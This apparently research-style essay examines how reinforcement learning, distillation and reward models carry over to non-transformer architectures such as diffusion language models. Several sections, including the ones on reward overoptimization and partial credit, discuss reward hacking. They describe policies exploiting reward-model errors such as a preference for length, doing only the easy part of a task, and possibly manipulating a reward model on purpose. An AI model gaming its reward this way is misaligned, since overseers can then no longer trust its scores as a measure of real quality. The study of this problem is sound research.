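| BGPO | ELBO with 16 samples | 83.9 | 48.9 | 56.7 | 58.7 |
| d1 | One prediction with the whole answer blanked out | 82.5 | 49.7 | 60.7 | 56.5 |
| Coupled-GRPO | Two complementary sets of blanks | 80.3 | 40.4 | 61.6 | 60.3 |
| SPG | Upper and lower bounds | 59.4 | 25.2 | 17.7 | 54.4 |

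On GSM8K, one method raised the score by 8.5 points and another, SPG, lowered it by 17.8. SPG's rewards fell during training, so the updates were making the model worse at the task it was practising, not teaching it to exploit a loophole in the checker.

SPG's failure on Dream doesn't show that SPG is a bad method, because it may come from training settings that suited a different model. Yang and colleagues used the same rewards and training settings throughout, including groups of eight answers and 16 samples for the methods that needed them, and they don't report adjusting the settings for each method. With the same settings, SPG raised LLaDA's GSM8K score from 76.5% to 83.5%. Zhan lists scores of 84.5% and 86.1% for SPG on LLaDA, and Tang and colleagues obtained similar ones.

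Lin and colleagues reported that BGPO raised LLaDA's score on Countdown from 19.5% to 87.5%. In DARE, LLaDA trained with BGPO ended at 10.0%, below the untrained model's 16.8%. Both teams built on verl and used groups of eight answers and 16 samples. Part of the gap may come from how they chose the final model. Lin and colleagues tested every 20 steps and kept the best checkpoint, so a collapse late in training wouldn't have affected their score.

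The untrained scores also depend on how the model generates its answers. When Yang and colleagues chose the best generation settings for each benchmark, Dream scored 83.2% on GSM8K without any reinforcement learning, only 2.5 points below CJ-GRPO's 85.7%. On HumanEval, the untrained model scored 78.1%, well above every trained version in the table. The trained versions might also have improved with better settings, but a laboratory could easily credit its training method with gains it could have had by changing the number of generation steps.

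These checks still support the finding that identical rewards led to GSM8K scores 26 points apart, depending on the method and how well its settings suited the model. Reusing the checker didn't prevent that gap. The results for LLaDA are more encouraging, and they matter more for a new architecture because LLaDA didn't start from a transformer's weights. All six methods tested on it raised its GSM8K score, to between 81.9% and 85.6%.

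### When the estimate is noisy

A noisy log-probability can do more harm than slowing training. Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Score Policy Optimization for Diffusion Language Models*, explain how a perfectly accurate reward can make the problem worse. In the four-answer example, the ordinary update keeps pushing the correct answer up with a strength of 1.73, even after the answer has become much more likely and even if the apparent change is mostly estimation error.

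Their remedy uses the reward to set a target as well as a direction. They replace the advantage A with A − λδ, where δ is the estimated rise in the answer's log-probability since the start of training, relative to the rest of its group, and λ controls how far the model may move. The push on the correct answer weakens as λδ approaches 1.73, stops at that value, and reverses beyond it. They report large gains on planning puzzles and competitive results in mathematics. The outer training loop stays the same, so here too researchers had to change the update but not the grader.

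Tang and colleagues avoid estimating the whole answer's probability. They take the model's earlier predictions for the blanks, shift them according to the answer's advantage, and train the network to match the result. On Sudoku, Dream's average score rose from 8.5% to 91.4%, compared with 71.8% for the best ELBO-based method they tested. On LLaDA the differences were smaller, and some of the competing scores came from other papers. The method still needs the network's probabilities for individual blanks, so it solves the problem for diffusion models but doesn't make training independent of the architecture.

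Noise probably doesn't fully explain the collapses. Yang and colleagues attribute much of the instability in DARE to estimating the ELBO from too few samples. Yet Coupled-GRPO, which in effect uses two samples, was among the most stable methods and reached 77.9% on Countdown with LLaDA, while BGPO collapsed with 16 samples. Researchers don't yet seem able to predict which substitute will work for a given model and task, and a laboratory with an entirely new architecture would have even less evidence to guide its choice.

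### Training without the log-probability

A laboratory can use its checkers without solving this problem. The simplest alternative is to generate many answers, keep the ones that pass, and train on them as ordinary demonstrations. This requires only the loss that the developers already used to train the network to produce text. For a diffusion model, that loss is again based on the ELBO, but the bound works well here because training only raises it, using correct answers.

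This approach wastes attempts. With rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the trainer uses one answer and throws away three, whereas GRPO also learns what to avoid. Softer versions keep the failures and weight each answer by the exponential of its advantage, but in this example a wrong answer still gets only about a tenth of the correct one's weight. Tang and colleagues criticise these methods for learning so little from wrong answers. For DMPO, one of these methods, they list an average of 80.8% on GSM8K and 25.6% on Sudoku with LLaDA, compared with 85.4% and 89.4% for their own method. DMPO's scores come from a different paper, so some of the gap may be due to different settings. The waste matters most when generating answers is slow, as it was in Zhan's experiments.

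Evolutionary search needs even less from the network. *Matching Accuracy, Different Geometry* (2026) describes a version in which the trainer makes N copies of the model and adds a different small random change εᵢ to the weights of each. It runs the copies on the tasks, converts their rewards to standardised scores Zᵢ, and moves the original weights θ towards the changes that did well:

θ_new = θ + α · (1/N) Σᵢ Zᵢ εᵢ

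Here α is the step size. The formula contains no probabilities or gradients, so it could train any network with adjustable weights, including one that gives no probabilities. The paper found that this approach could match GRPO's accuracy on existing language models.

This generality requires more computation. Ordinary reinforcement learning can generate thousands of attempts from one set of weights, but evolutionary search has to run N different sets for every update. Each copy provides only an overall score, while a gradient indicates how to adjust every weight. The method also depends on small random changes to the weights noticeably changing the score, which is more likely for a model that already solves some of the tasks. The comparison with GRPO started from trained language models, so it doesn't show that the method would work on a new architecture that is still weak.

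## Getting the first successes

GRPO and evolutionary search both work by comparing attempts, so neither can improve a model that fails every time. A laboratory could connect its checkers to a new architecture on the first day, but their results would not help train it until some of its attempts succeeded.

### How likely is a first success?

Suppose each attempt at a task succeeds with probability p. If the model makes 16 attempts, as NVIDIA's models did, the chance that at least one succeeds is

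1 − (1 − p)¹⁶

| Success rate p | Chance of at least one success in 16 attempts | Average number of 16-attempt groups needed to see a success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 81% | 1.2 |
| 0.001 | 1.6% | 63 |
| 0.000001 | 0.0016% | 62,500 |

NVIDIA's main reinforcement learning run for Nemotron 3 Ultra included about 1.46 million attempts. At a success rate of one in a million, the whole run would have produced one or two successes.

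*What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to reinforcement learning, describes a bug-free run in which the reward stayed at exactly zero for 156 steps. The task was far too hard for the model, so every group of attempts contained only failures. The guide recommends starting with easier tasks and checking before a run that some groups contain both successes and failures.

A model that can't yet write a sentence has a much lower chance of success. With random weights, it gives every token about the same probability. If its vocabulary has 100,000 tokens, the chance of producing one particular ten-token answer is about 1 in 10⁵⁰. Many tasks accept more than one wording, but that barely changes the odds. Extra attempts are useless at such rates, so the laboratory has to raise the success rate p by other means before reinforcement learning can begin.

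### Text and borrowed demonstrations

Today's models get their first successes mainly because of pretraining. NVIDIA pretrained Nemotron 3 Ultra on 20 trillion tokens, choosing the first 15 trillion mainly for variety and the last 5 trillion for quality. A laboratory could reuse text like this for a new architecture, but it would have to pay for the computation again, and the architecture would have to learn efficiently from that much text.

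Existing models can also improve the text. NVIDIA generated questions and answers modelled on the training portions of public datasets, then tested them in 100 billion tokens of further pretraining. On GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, the model scored 41.9 with this material and 30.8 without it. Its score on MMLU-Pro, a broader test of knowledge, rose only from 64.8 to 66.6, so some of the GPQA gain may come from familiarity with that style of question.

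Demonstrations then teach the model to attempt tasks in the required form. Other developers' models wrote most of Ultra's demonstrations. NVIDIA used DeepSeek-V3.2 to produce most of about 370,000 command-line conversations, and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B to write 3.5 million solutions to programming problems. It used MiniMax-M2.5 and Qwen3-Coder to generate attempts at resolving GitHub issues, and discarded attempts that changed the code without running any tests or kept alternating between edits and tests without making progress.

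Demonstrations are the easiest resource to carry over from transformers to a new architecture. They are plain text, so the new model only has to be able to learn from text and doesn't need the old model's probabilities or tokenizer. The laboratory also pays to generate them only once. Terms of use may, however, restrict training on a rival's outputs.

*Wan-R1* (2026) reports a similar need for demonstrations in a video-generation model, Wan2.2-TI2V-5B. The model almost never solved a maze exactly, and applying reinforcement learning to it directly gave poor results. Applying reinforcement learning after supervised fine-tuning gave substantially better results than fine-tuning alone.

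### Easier tasks and partial credit

If a model can solve some tasks but not the ones that matter, the laboratory can mix in easier versions. Prakash and Buvanesh (2025), in *What Can You Do When You Have Zero Rewards During RL?*, tested this on a puzzle. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, a small transformer, had to list the path from the centre of a network to a given end point. The network had ten branches running from the centre, each with ten nodes. Ordinary reinforcement learning failed because the model never gave a correct answer. Three methods designed for rare rewards also failed.

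One of these methods, VinePPO, tries to reward individual steps. It runs several continuations from just before and just after each step, and credits the step if the success rate is higher after it. When every continuation fails, both rates are zero and no step gets credit. Another method measures progress with a helper model. Prakash and Buvanesh tried two helpers, which could already solve about 65% and 85% of the puzzles. The helpers gave feedback on at least half of the steps, but the model being trained still never solved a puzzle and often ended up repeating the same characters or words. Prakash and Buvanesh suspect that the helpers were too different from the model being trained.

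Mixing in puzzles with five branches of five nodes did work. The training algorithm stayed the same, and the model eventually solved the large puzzles as well. Puzzles easier than these didn't help on their own. When puzzles had only two branches, the model learned to try two and then answer, and when paths had only two nodes, it learned to look up the answer directly. Combining all the difficulty levels also worked, so a laboratory may not have to know in advance which tasks will help.

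The evidence comes from one small model and one puzzle. Prakash and Buvanesh also acknowledge that the method needs some initial success on the easy tasks. A model that can't write a sentence would fail even the easy tasks.

Partial credit can help a model reach its first success sooner. A coding checker could count the tests that pass, or an environment could add up the scores of separate checks, as ClawEnvKit does. Unlike VinePPO's step rewards, partial credit doesn't depend on the model completing the whole task. It requires changing the checker but not the architecture, though the model still has to produce output the checker can read. The model may also learn to do only the easy part of the task, much as Qwen did when it trained on the very easy puzzles.

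### Converting a trained transformer

A laboratory can skip most of the early training if its new model can start from a transformer's weights. Bie, Cao and colleagues (2025) did this in *LLaDA2.0* for two diffusion models, with 16 billion and 100 billion parameters. They started from the weights of Ling-mini-2.0 and Ling-flash-2.0, which write left to right, whereas the earlier diffusion model LLaDA was pretrained from scratch. They note that diffusion models trained from scratch had typically stayed at 8 billion parameters or fewer because of the cost.

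Their method treats a left-to-right model as a block-by-block diffusion model whose blocks each contain one token. The conversion has three phases:

1. Increase the block size in stages, from 1 token to 4, 32, 64 and finally 4,096, so that the model gradually learns to use text on both sides of a blank.
2. Train on a large amount of text at 4,096 tokens, where the whole sequence is a single block.
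3. Reduce the block size in stages to a small value such as 32, so that the finished model generates text efficiently.

An abrupt switch often makes training unstable and destroys much of the original model's knowledge. Even the gradual version had a problem with the token that marks a blank. This token had never appeared in the Ling models' original training, so its internal representation had shrunk towards zero, which could make the weight updates explode. To prevent this, the team added random noise to the representation early in the new training. Resetting it completely would have been simpler, but could have damaged what the rest of the network had learned.

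Across Bie and colleagues' benchmarks, the 100-billion-parameter model averaged 73.18, slightly above the 72.15 of its parent, Ling-flash-2.0. The smaller model averaged 64.34, slightly below Ling-mini-2.0's 65.77. The gaps were much larger on some individual benchmarks. The larger model scored 50.45 on Nexus, a test of calling software functions, where its parent scored 36.25, but only 4.27 on the mathematics benchmark HARDMath2, where its parent scored 23.70. The converted models also went through their own fine-tuning, which could also have caused these differences. A version trained to make more confident predictions generated 535 tokens per second, about twice as many as Ling-flash-2.0 or a similar Qwen model.

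LLaDA2.0 kept the transformer's layers and changed which tokens they could attend to and what they predicted. Conversion can also work when some layers are different. In *The Mamba in the Llama* (2024), Wang, Paliotta and colleagues replaced attention layers in trained transformers with Mamba layers. They initialised the new layers from the attention weights and reused most of the other weights directly. A design with no counterpart to a transformer's layers could reuse much less of a trained model.

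### A teacher that scores every token

On-policy distillation can work between networks with quite different designs. The student makes its own attempts, and a stronger model, the teacher, scores each token according to how likely it would have been to write it. In simplified form, the score is

Aₜ = log π_T(yₜ | sₜ) − log π_S(yₜ | sₜ)

Here yₜ is the token the student wrote, sₜ is the task and everything written before that token, and π_T and π_S are the probabilities the teacher and student give that token. If the teacher gives the token a probability of 0.6 and the student 0.2, the score is about +1.10 and training makes the token more likely. If the teacher gives it 0.05 and the student 0.5, the score is about −2.30 and training makes it less likely. A failed attempt of 1,000 tokens gets 1,000 scores this way, whereas it would get a single zero from a checker.

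NVIDIA used this method in the final stage of Nemotron 3 Ultra's main training. The earlier reinforcement learning run used so many environments that each subject got only a small share of every batch. NVIDIA therefore trained more than ten specialist teachers, in subjects such as software engineering, web search and office work, and distilled them into one student. Each of the student's attempts went to the teacher for that subject. NVIDIA then trained several new teachers from the improved student and repeated the process.

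| Benchmark | Student before | Student after | Teacher | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terminal Bench 2.0 | 44.5 | 54.0 | 50.0 | 173% |
| SWE-Bench Verified | 65.8 | 71.7 | 72.5 | 88% |
| GDPVal | 28.9 | 46.7 | 49.5 | 86% |
| BrowseComp | 31.0 | 44.4 | 51.0 | 67% |
| IMOAnswerBench | 84.5 | 88.6 | 92.5 | 51% |
| LiveCodeBench v6 | 87.4 | 89.0 | 92.4 | 32% |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 25.6 | 26.7 | 32.1 | 17% |

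The student needed only one attempt at each task, and NVIDIA found no benefit from more. Each batch had 1,024 attempts, compared with 8,192 in the main reinforcement learning run, although a single attempt could be as long as 192,000 tokens. NVIDIA's published recipe uses 224 nodes for distillation, of which 20 run the teachers. Training the teachers takes additional compute, and the software engineering teacher alone uses 128 nodes by default.

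The teacher's scores are only useful if the student already writes in a similar way. NVIDIA found that distillation worked poorly when the student and a teacher had learned from different demonstrations, even though both came from the same original model. Briefly fine-tuning the student on the teacher's data before distillation helped a great deal with office work and web search. The student's GDPVal score after distillation was 46.7 with this step and 35.3 without it.

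The same preparation made almost no difference on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard academic questions. NVIDIA attributes this to how rarely the student's own attempts used the new ways of reasoning that the teacher had learned from solutions written by DeepSeek-V4-Pro. The teacher therefore had little chance to reward them.

A new architecture therefore needs pretraining and demonstrations before on-policy distillation. A teacher can score every token of a nonsensical answer, but those scores are unlikely to lead the student to a good one. A diffusion model writes tokens in a different order from a left-to-right teacher, so its trainer would need another way to compare the two models' probabilities.

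### When the tokens don't match

Training a student on a teacher's probabilities is also harder if the two use different tokenizers, the programs that divide text into tokens. One might treat "unhelpful" as a single token while the other splits it into "un" and "helpful", so the models would assign probabilities to different tokens. A laboratory can avoid this by giving its new architecture the teacher's tokenizer, but not if the design reads individual characters or the teachers come from several model families.

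*Breaking the Tokenizer Barrier* (2026) describes how to line up the two versions. The trainer converts the student's answer to plain text and splits it with the teacher's tokenizer. It then steps through both sequences together, extending the shorter fragment until the two match, and uses the teacher's probabilities for each matching stretch.

In practice, most tokens match one to one. *Rethinking Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation* (Hou, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) studied three student-teacher pairs whose vocabularies overlapped by only 39% to 65%, but 86% to 97% of the tokens the students wrote had an exact counterpart in the teacher's version of the text. The team trained the students on those tokens alone and measured their average accuracy in mathematics and programming.

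| Teacher | Student | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 26.96 | 32.86 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Phi-4-mini-instruct | 36.55 | 42.49 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B-Base | 29.56 | 47.35 |

The only student without instruction training gained the most. This is encouraging for a new architecture that has been pretrained but has had little other preparation.

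Researchers disagree about how to handle the tokens that don't match. *SimCT* (2026) argues that ignoring them discards much of the teacher's information, and reports gains from comparing short sequences of several tokens. When Hou and colleagues added feedback on the unmatched tokens, using a different formula from SimCT's, accuracy fell by 0.27 to 1.20 points in all 18 settings they tried. Their simpler method also beat SimCT by about one point on each pair, though they ran that comparison themselves. Both approaches improved all three students considerably, so the disagreement affects a fairly small part of the gain.

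Other results suggest that different tokenizers are a manageable problem. *Cross-Tokenizer On-Policy Distillation via Byte-Prefix Marginalization* (2026) reports that its best method closed 33.5% to 43.9% of the gap between a student and three teachers. *Beyond Token Alignment* (2026) extends the approach to a teacher with one trillion parameters and a student with 35 billion. But these students were already working language models, so the results don't show how well distillation would work on an unfamiliar kind of network.

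### Do students inherit their teachers' limits?

If a new architecture learns from transformers, it may copy their mistakes and stop improving once it reaches their level. The formula for on-policy distillation partly supports this objection. When the student and teacher give every token the same probability, all the scores are zero, so the student learns nothing more from the teacher.

A student can still outperform a teacher by learning from several teachers. NVIDIA's student scored 54.0 on Terminal Bench, while the teacher trained for command-line work scored 50.0. The student did especially well on data science tasks, and NVIDIA suggests it learned useful skills from the office-work training.

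A student trained on demonstrations can also outperform the model that wrote them, especially if the laboratory keeps only the correct ones. NVIDIA trained its general reasoning teacher on 40 billion tokens of demonstrations, mostly written by DeepSeek-V4-Pro, and then with reinforcement learning. This model scored 92.5 on IMOAnswerBench, compared with 88.0 for DeepSeek-V4-Pro at its "High" setting. It scored lower than DeepSeek-V4-Pro on Humanity's Last Exam (32.1 to 34.5) and within about a point of it on the four other benchmarks NVIDIA reported. DeepSeek-V4-Pro may have run at a stronger setting when it wrote some of the solutions, which would make this comparison too favourable to NVIDIA's model.

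Checkers are the most direct way for a model to surpass its teacher, because they score the result rather than its similarity to someone else's answer. After training on the demonstrations, NVIDIA gave the reasoning model further reinforcement learning on programming contests. Its LiveCodeBench score rose from 90.0 to 92.4, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored 89.8.

A laboratory could therefore use transformers to get its new model started, then rely on checkers to improve it. The model might still keep using methods that suit transformers, such as writing out long chains of reasoning, when its own design would allow a better approach. NVIDIA's results can't rule this out, because NVIDIA's student model was partly a transformer and generated text token by token.

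### Learners that start without language

Some researchers want to avoid this inheritance altogether. A system that starts from random weights and learns language late would be able to use very few of the environments that labs have been buying.

| Environment | What the learner receives and does | Usable without language? | What it could learn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board and video games | Positions or images; moves or button presses | Yes | Planning, prediction and timing |
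| Simulated robots | Sensor readings; movements | Yes | Physical control and the effects of actions |
| Mazes and visual puzzles | Grids or images; simple actions | Yes, if the rules aren't written down | Search and discovering rules |
| Imitation websites | Screenshots; clicks and typing | Barely | Where to click, but little about why |
| Mathematics, GitHub issues, office work | Text and files; text and commands | No | Almost nothing until it can read |

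A first success is much more likely in the usable environments. In a maze with four possible moves, random play has a one in 64 chance of making three correct moves in a row, so 16 attempts include at least one success about 22% of the time. For ten correct moves in a row, the chance per attempt falls to about one in a million. A learner could start with short mazes and move on to longer ones without demonstrations.

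Games between two copies of the same learner are better still, because one copy wins every game that isn't a draw, however badly both play. The learner therefore nearly always has a success to learn from. DeepMind's AlphaZero (Silver et al., 2017) learned chess and Go this way, starting from random weights.

More recent evidence comes from Minecraft, a video game that can be played without an opponent. Dreamer, a system that learns a world model, collected diamonds in the game without human demonstrations (*Nature*, 2025). Its developers rewarded it for each of twelve milestones on the way to a diamond, such as collecting wood and making a pickaxe. This partial credit worked because random behaviour sometimes reached the first milestone.

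None of this shows that the learner would then find language or office work easier. The puzzle experiments by Prakash and Buvanesh suggest that practice on an easy task transfers to a hard one when both need the same skill, such as searching several branches, but not when the easy task allows a shortcut. Playing chess and fixing GitHub issues both involve planning, but a learner would learn nothing about Python from chess. The model in *Wan-R1* had already learned to generate video, yet it almost never solved a maze until it had seen demonstrations, which is a reason for caution about learning from visual input alone.

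Such a learner would therefore still need a large amount of text before it could use most existing environments. Learning from that text might take very little computing, even starting from random weights, if *Foom & Doom 1* is right about brain-like learners. Once the learner could read and write, it could use the same demonstrations and checkers as any other model.

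## Reward models trained from transformers

No program can check whether a reply to an angry customer is tactful or a summary is useful, so developers score this kind of work with reward models. A laboratory could connect an existing reward model, like a checker, to any system that writes. But reward models learn their standards from examples. Nearly all of today's reward models for text are transformers, and their examples were mostly answers that other transformers wrote.

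### From pairs of answers to a score

A developer usually starts with a trained language model and adds a scoring head, a small layer that outputs one number for a prompt and its answer. People, or another model, compare pairs of answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Training then adjusts the network so that chosen answers score higher than rejected ones. The usual formula comes from a 1952 paper on paired comparisons by Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry. If r_A and r_B are the scores of two answers, the probability that a person prefers A is

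P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

Equal scores give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, and a difference of 2 gives 88%. Only the difference matters, so a score of 4 is meaningless on its own.

During training, the penalty for each pair is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the actual choice. The penalty is 0.31 if the chosen answer scores 1 point higher than the rejected one, and 1.31 if it scores 1 point lower, in which case the weights change more.

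The formula has no term for the network that wrote the answers. *Reinforcement Learning-driven Diffusion Models* (2026), a survey covering images and language, gives the same formula for diffusion models.

### Choosing answers and training on scores

The simplest use of a reward model is best-of-N sampling. The policy writes N answers, the reward model scores them, and the user sees only the highest-scoring one. The policy's weights stay the same, so any architecture that can write several different answers can use this method.

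A laboratory can also train the policy to earn higher scores. One common method is proximal policy optimization (PPO), an older relative of GRPO that also needs the policy's log-probabilities. Each update makes high-scoring text more likely, so the answers change slightly from one batch to the next. After thousands of updates, the policy may be writing text unlike the reward model's training data. Training can then build any consistent scoring error into the policy's behavior.

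### The same reward models in both uses

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) tested reward models in both ways. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six areas: factual accuracy, precise instructions, mathematics, safety, staying on topic, and questions with several correct answers. For most prompts, the reward model has to score one correct answer above three wrong ones, so guessing would give 25%. The best model tested scored 84.1%.

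For best-of-N, they used one model to generate answers, Tulu 3 8B SFT, which the Allen Institute for AI made by fine-tuning Meta's Llama 3.1 8B. It wrote 16 answers to each prompt from seven existing tests of mathematics, programming, knowledge and instruction following. They then calculated how well the model would have scored with each of 113 reward models picking its answers. The reward models' scores on the benchmark correlated at 0.87 with these results, so a laboratory that only wants to select answers can reasonably choose a reward model by its benchmark score.

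The results were very different in training. The team used 17 reward models to train the same Tulu model with PPO. Before this training, the model averaged 54.1 on nine tests. The preference data came from two collections, Tulu's own and Skywork.

| Reward model started from | Preference data | Runs | RewardBench 2 score | Best-of-16 average | Average after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tulu 3 8B SFT, or a later version of it | Tulu, with or without Skywork | 9 | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
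| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Skywork only | 2 | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | Tulu, with or without Skywork | 3 | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |
| Tulu 3 8B SFT | Deliberately bad models, as a control | 3 | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |

(The two averages cover different sets of tests, so they can't be compared with each other.)

The three reward models that started from Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, Meta's own fine-tuned version, were the best of the 17 at selecting answers but among the worst when used for training. With both collections of preference data and the same training settings, the Tulu-based reward model raised the policy's average by 6.3 points, while two Llama-based ones raised it by 0.4 and 1.7. Weakening the penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point didn't remove the gap.

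Among the nine reward models in the first row, the benchmark score had little relation to how well the policy performed after training. A policy trained with a reward model that scored 49.8 reached 60.2, while one trained with a Llama-based reward model that scored 72.9 reached 54.5. *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024) had already reported a similar problem with the original RewardBench, where higher scores among the top reward models correlated with worse results after training.

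Malik and colleagues conclude that a developer should "take the recipe" for a good reward model instead of the finished checkpoint, keeping the preference data and training method but starting from a model in the policy's own lineage. In their results, sharing a pretrained model was not enough. Tulu and Llama Instruct both descend from Llama 3.1 8B Base and differ only in what Ai2 and Meta did afterwards, but that difference removed most of the gain.

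This shows that a mismatch between the policy and the reward model can do significant harm, but not that a difference in architecture makes the harm worse, because every model in the PPO runs was a transformer with the same tokenizer. A new architecture pretrained from scratch would share no earlier checkpoint with existing reward models, which is a reason to expect at least as much trouble. But if the problem comes from behavior learned in fine-tuning, a new architecture trained on suitable demonstrations might fit an existing reward model better than some transformers do. The evidence for the effect of the starting checkpoint is also thin, since it comes from three runs with one small policy.

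### How training outruns the reward model

The usual explanation is that the policy writes text unlike the reward model's training data, and training then makes the text even less like that data. For example, if longer answers were usually better in the preference data, the reward model may learn to reward length itself. This does little harm while the policy writes answers of ordinary length, but during training the policy can get higher rewards by writing longer and longer answers, well after the extra text stops being useful.

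Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, measured this effect at OpenAI using GPT-3 models. Asking people to judge every answer would have cost too much, so they let a reward model with 6 billion parameters stand in for human judgement. It labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, most of which they used to train smaller reward models. They then optimised policies against the smaller models and checked the answers with the large one. The large model's score, which represented true quality, rose at first and later fell. For reinforcement learning, it followed the formula

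R(d) = d(α − β log d)

Here d is the square root of the KL divergence, a measure of how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from their starting point. α describes how quickly quality rises early on, and β describes how quickly the gain shrinks. Quality peaks where the slope, α − β log d − β, is zero, which gives log d = α/β − 1.

If α is 1 and β is 0.5, the improvement in quality peaks at 1.36, when d = 2.72. It falls to 1.23 at d = 4 and to zero at d = 7.39. A less robust reward model has a higher β. If β is 0.8 instead, the improvement peaks at 1.03, when d = 1.28. Gao and colleagues found that β fell steadily as they made the reward model larger.

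Best-of-N moves the policy's output much less than reinforcement learning does. Its KL divergence is log N − (N − 1)/N, so d, the square root of that divergence, is only about 1.35 for the best of 16 answers and 2.43 for the best of 1,000. Gao's team warn that the same distance can mean different amounts of optimisation in the two methods. Still, unlike reinforcement learning, best-of-N can only choose among answers that the original policy might have written.

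Some of the RewardBench 2 results fit this explanation well. The Llama-based reward models were very good at ranking Tulu's ordinary answers, so the problem must have started once training changed those answers. Other results fit less well. One Llama-based reward model learned only from Tulu's preference data, which includes answers by the policy it went on to train, so it was already familiar with that policy's text. The policy still scored only 56.4 when trained with it, compared with 59.5 and 60.3 when trained with two Tulu-based reward models that had the same data and settings.

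The starting checkpoint may affect how a reward model judges text that it hasn't seen before. Malik and colleagues compared scores for eight models' answers to 977 prompts and found that reward models tend to score text from their own base model slightly higher. They don't establish whether this bias causes the difference in PPO, and the mechanism is still unclear.

The 2022 experiments also suggest that a more capable policy isn't necessarily better at exploiting a reward model. Policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same distance, and with almost the same gap between apparent and true quality. This is mildly reassuring about a new architecture that is simply stronger. But the OpenAI team didn't expect that their models could deliberately manipulate a reward model, and they caution that the formula may not hold for systems that can.

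Later work found the same rise and fall without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on the preference pairs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) measured quality for this family of methods by GPT-4's judgements and found that the 2022 formula fitted the results well. A simpler quadratic curve in d fitted about equally well, so the good fit is not strong evidence for the exact formula. Discarding the reward model therefore doesn't avoid the problem. DPO also needs the policy's log-probabilities for both answers in each pair, and a diffusion language model can only estimate these.

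### Sensitivity to wording and format

Small changes in presentation can also make a reward model score an answer wrongly. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) altered the pairs from the original RewardBench in 28 ways that should not affect which answer is better, such as paraphrasing text, adding typos, putting spaces around punctuation and renaming variables in programs. They tested ten leading reward models, and all types and sizes lost accuracy.

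The clearest example comes from the mathematics questions, where every correct solution in the original benchmark gave its final answer in a box and every incorrect one gave it under an "Answer" heading. Swapping the two formats could lower accuracy from above 95% to 73% (guessing would give 50%), so the reward models had partly been recognising the box. Some of the other changes lowered accuracy to below 50%.

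A model with a new architecture might well lay out or phrase its answers in unfamiliar ways, particularly if it was trained on different demonstrations. Its reward could then rise or fall for reasons unrelated to quality, and training would strengthen whichever habits scored well. The ranking of the reward models also changed. Among the seven with scoring heads, the one most accurate on the original pairs lost its lead under 18 of the 28 changes. A laboratory therefore can't assume that the best reward model for familiar text will be the best for its own model's text.

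Part of this weakness is easy to fix in advance. Wu and colleagues trained a reward model to give similar scores to an answer and its paraphrase. Altering the text then reduced accuracy on ordinary chat questions by 7.9 points instead of 15.3, and the improvement extended to kinds of alteration that were not in the training data. However, accuracy on the unaltered questions fell from 93.6% to 90.5%. The method uses automatic paraphrases of existing answers, so a laboratory could apply it before the new architecture had produced any text.

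### Values that come from the base model

A reward model gets some of its preferences from the pretrained model it starts from, rather than from the preference data or the people who labelled it. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026) asked ten leading reward models questions such as "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" and had each model score every token in its vocabulary as a possible answer. One developer had trained a pair of reward models on the same preference data, starting one from Google's Gemma and the other from Llama. The Gemma-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Love", and the Llama-based model gave its highest scores to versions of "Freedom".

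The team found the same pattern using 54 versions of the question, half asking for something good, such as the greatest thing ever, and half for something bad, such as the worst. For good things, reward models that started from Llama ranked words about individual achievement higher than those that started from Gemma did, while the Gemma models favoured words about relationships. For bad things, the preferences were reversed. The same difference appeared in the probabilities that the pretrained models gave to these words before any preference training.

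To see whether more data would remove the difference, the team trained their own reward models from Llama and Gemma with identical data and settings. The gap narrowed early in training and then levelled off, and largely closing it took roughly 100,000 preference pairs. A third family, Alibaba's Qwen, still differed from both after 100,000 pairs. Another group's Llama and Gemma reward models showed a striking gap after more than 630,000 pairs, although that group used a training method that preserves more of the original model.

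Training a new architecture with a reward model trained from a transformer will push the new model towards whatever that transformer's pretraining favoured. This happens even if the new model learned quite different values from its own pretraining, or the laboratory chose its preference data carefully. Best-of-N has a milder version of this problem, because the reward model still determines which answers people see.

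It is less certain how strongly these biases affect a trained policy, because Christian and colleagues mostly studied one-word answers and measured the reward models' scores, not the behaviour of policies trained on them. Building a reward model from the new architecture wouldn't remove the problem, since it would have biases from its own pretraining. Llama and Gemma differ in their data as well as their design, so the results don't show whether the architecture itself influences these values.

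### Transformer reward models on other architectures

NVIDIA has trained a hybrid model on a transformer's judgements. *Nemotron 3 Super* lists Qwen3-Nemotron-235B-A22B-GenRM-2603 among the released models and describes it as the "GenRM used for RLHF". Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the usual name for training a policy on preference scores. A generative reward model (GenRM) outputs its judgement as text rather than as a number from a scoring head. This one started from Qwen3, a transformer from a different model family from the hybrid's.

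This is the best evidence that a laboratory can use a reward model across both architectures and lineages, and it comes from a large, widely released model. It seems to conflict with the poor results for Llama-based reward models, but several things could explain the difference. NVIDIA's reward model was far larger than the 8-billion-parameter ones in the PPO experiments, and larger reward models are more robust. The hybrid was also trained on demonstrations from Qwen and other transformers, so its writing was probably not very different from the text a Qwen-based grader was trained on. Preference training was also one of several stages, alongside training in environments with checkers. Someone would have to repeat the run with a reward model made from the hybrid to find out how much the mismatch hurt the results.

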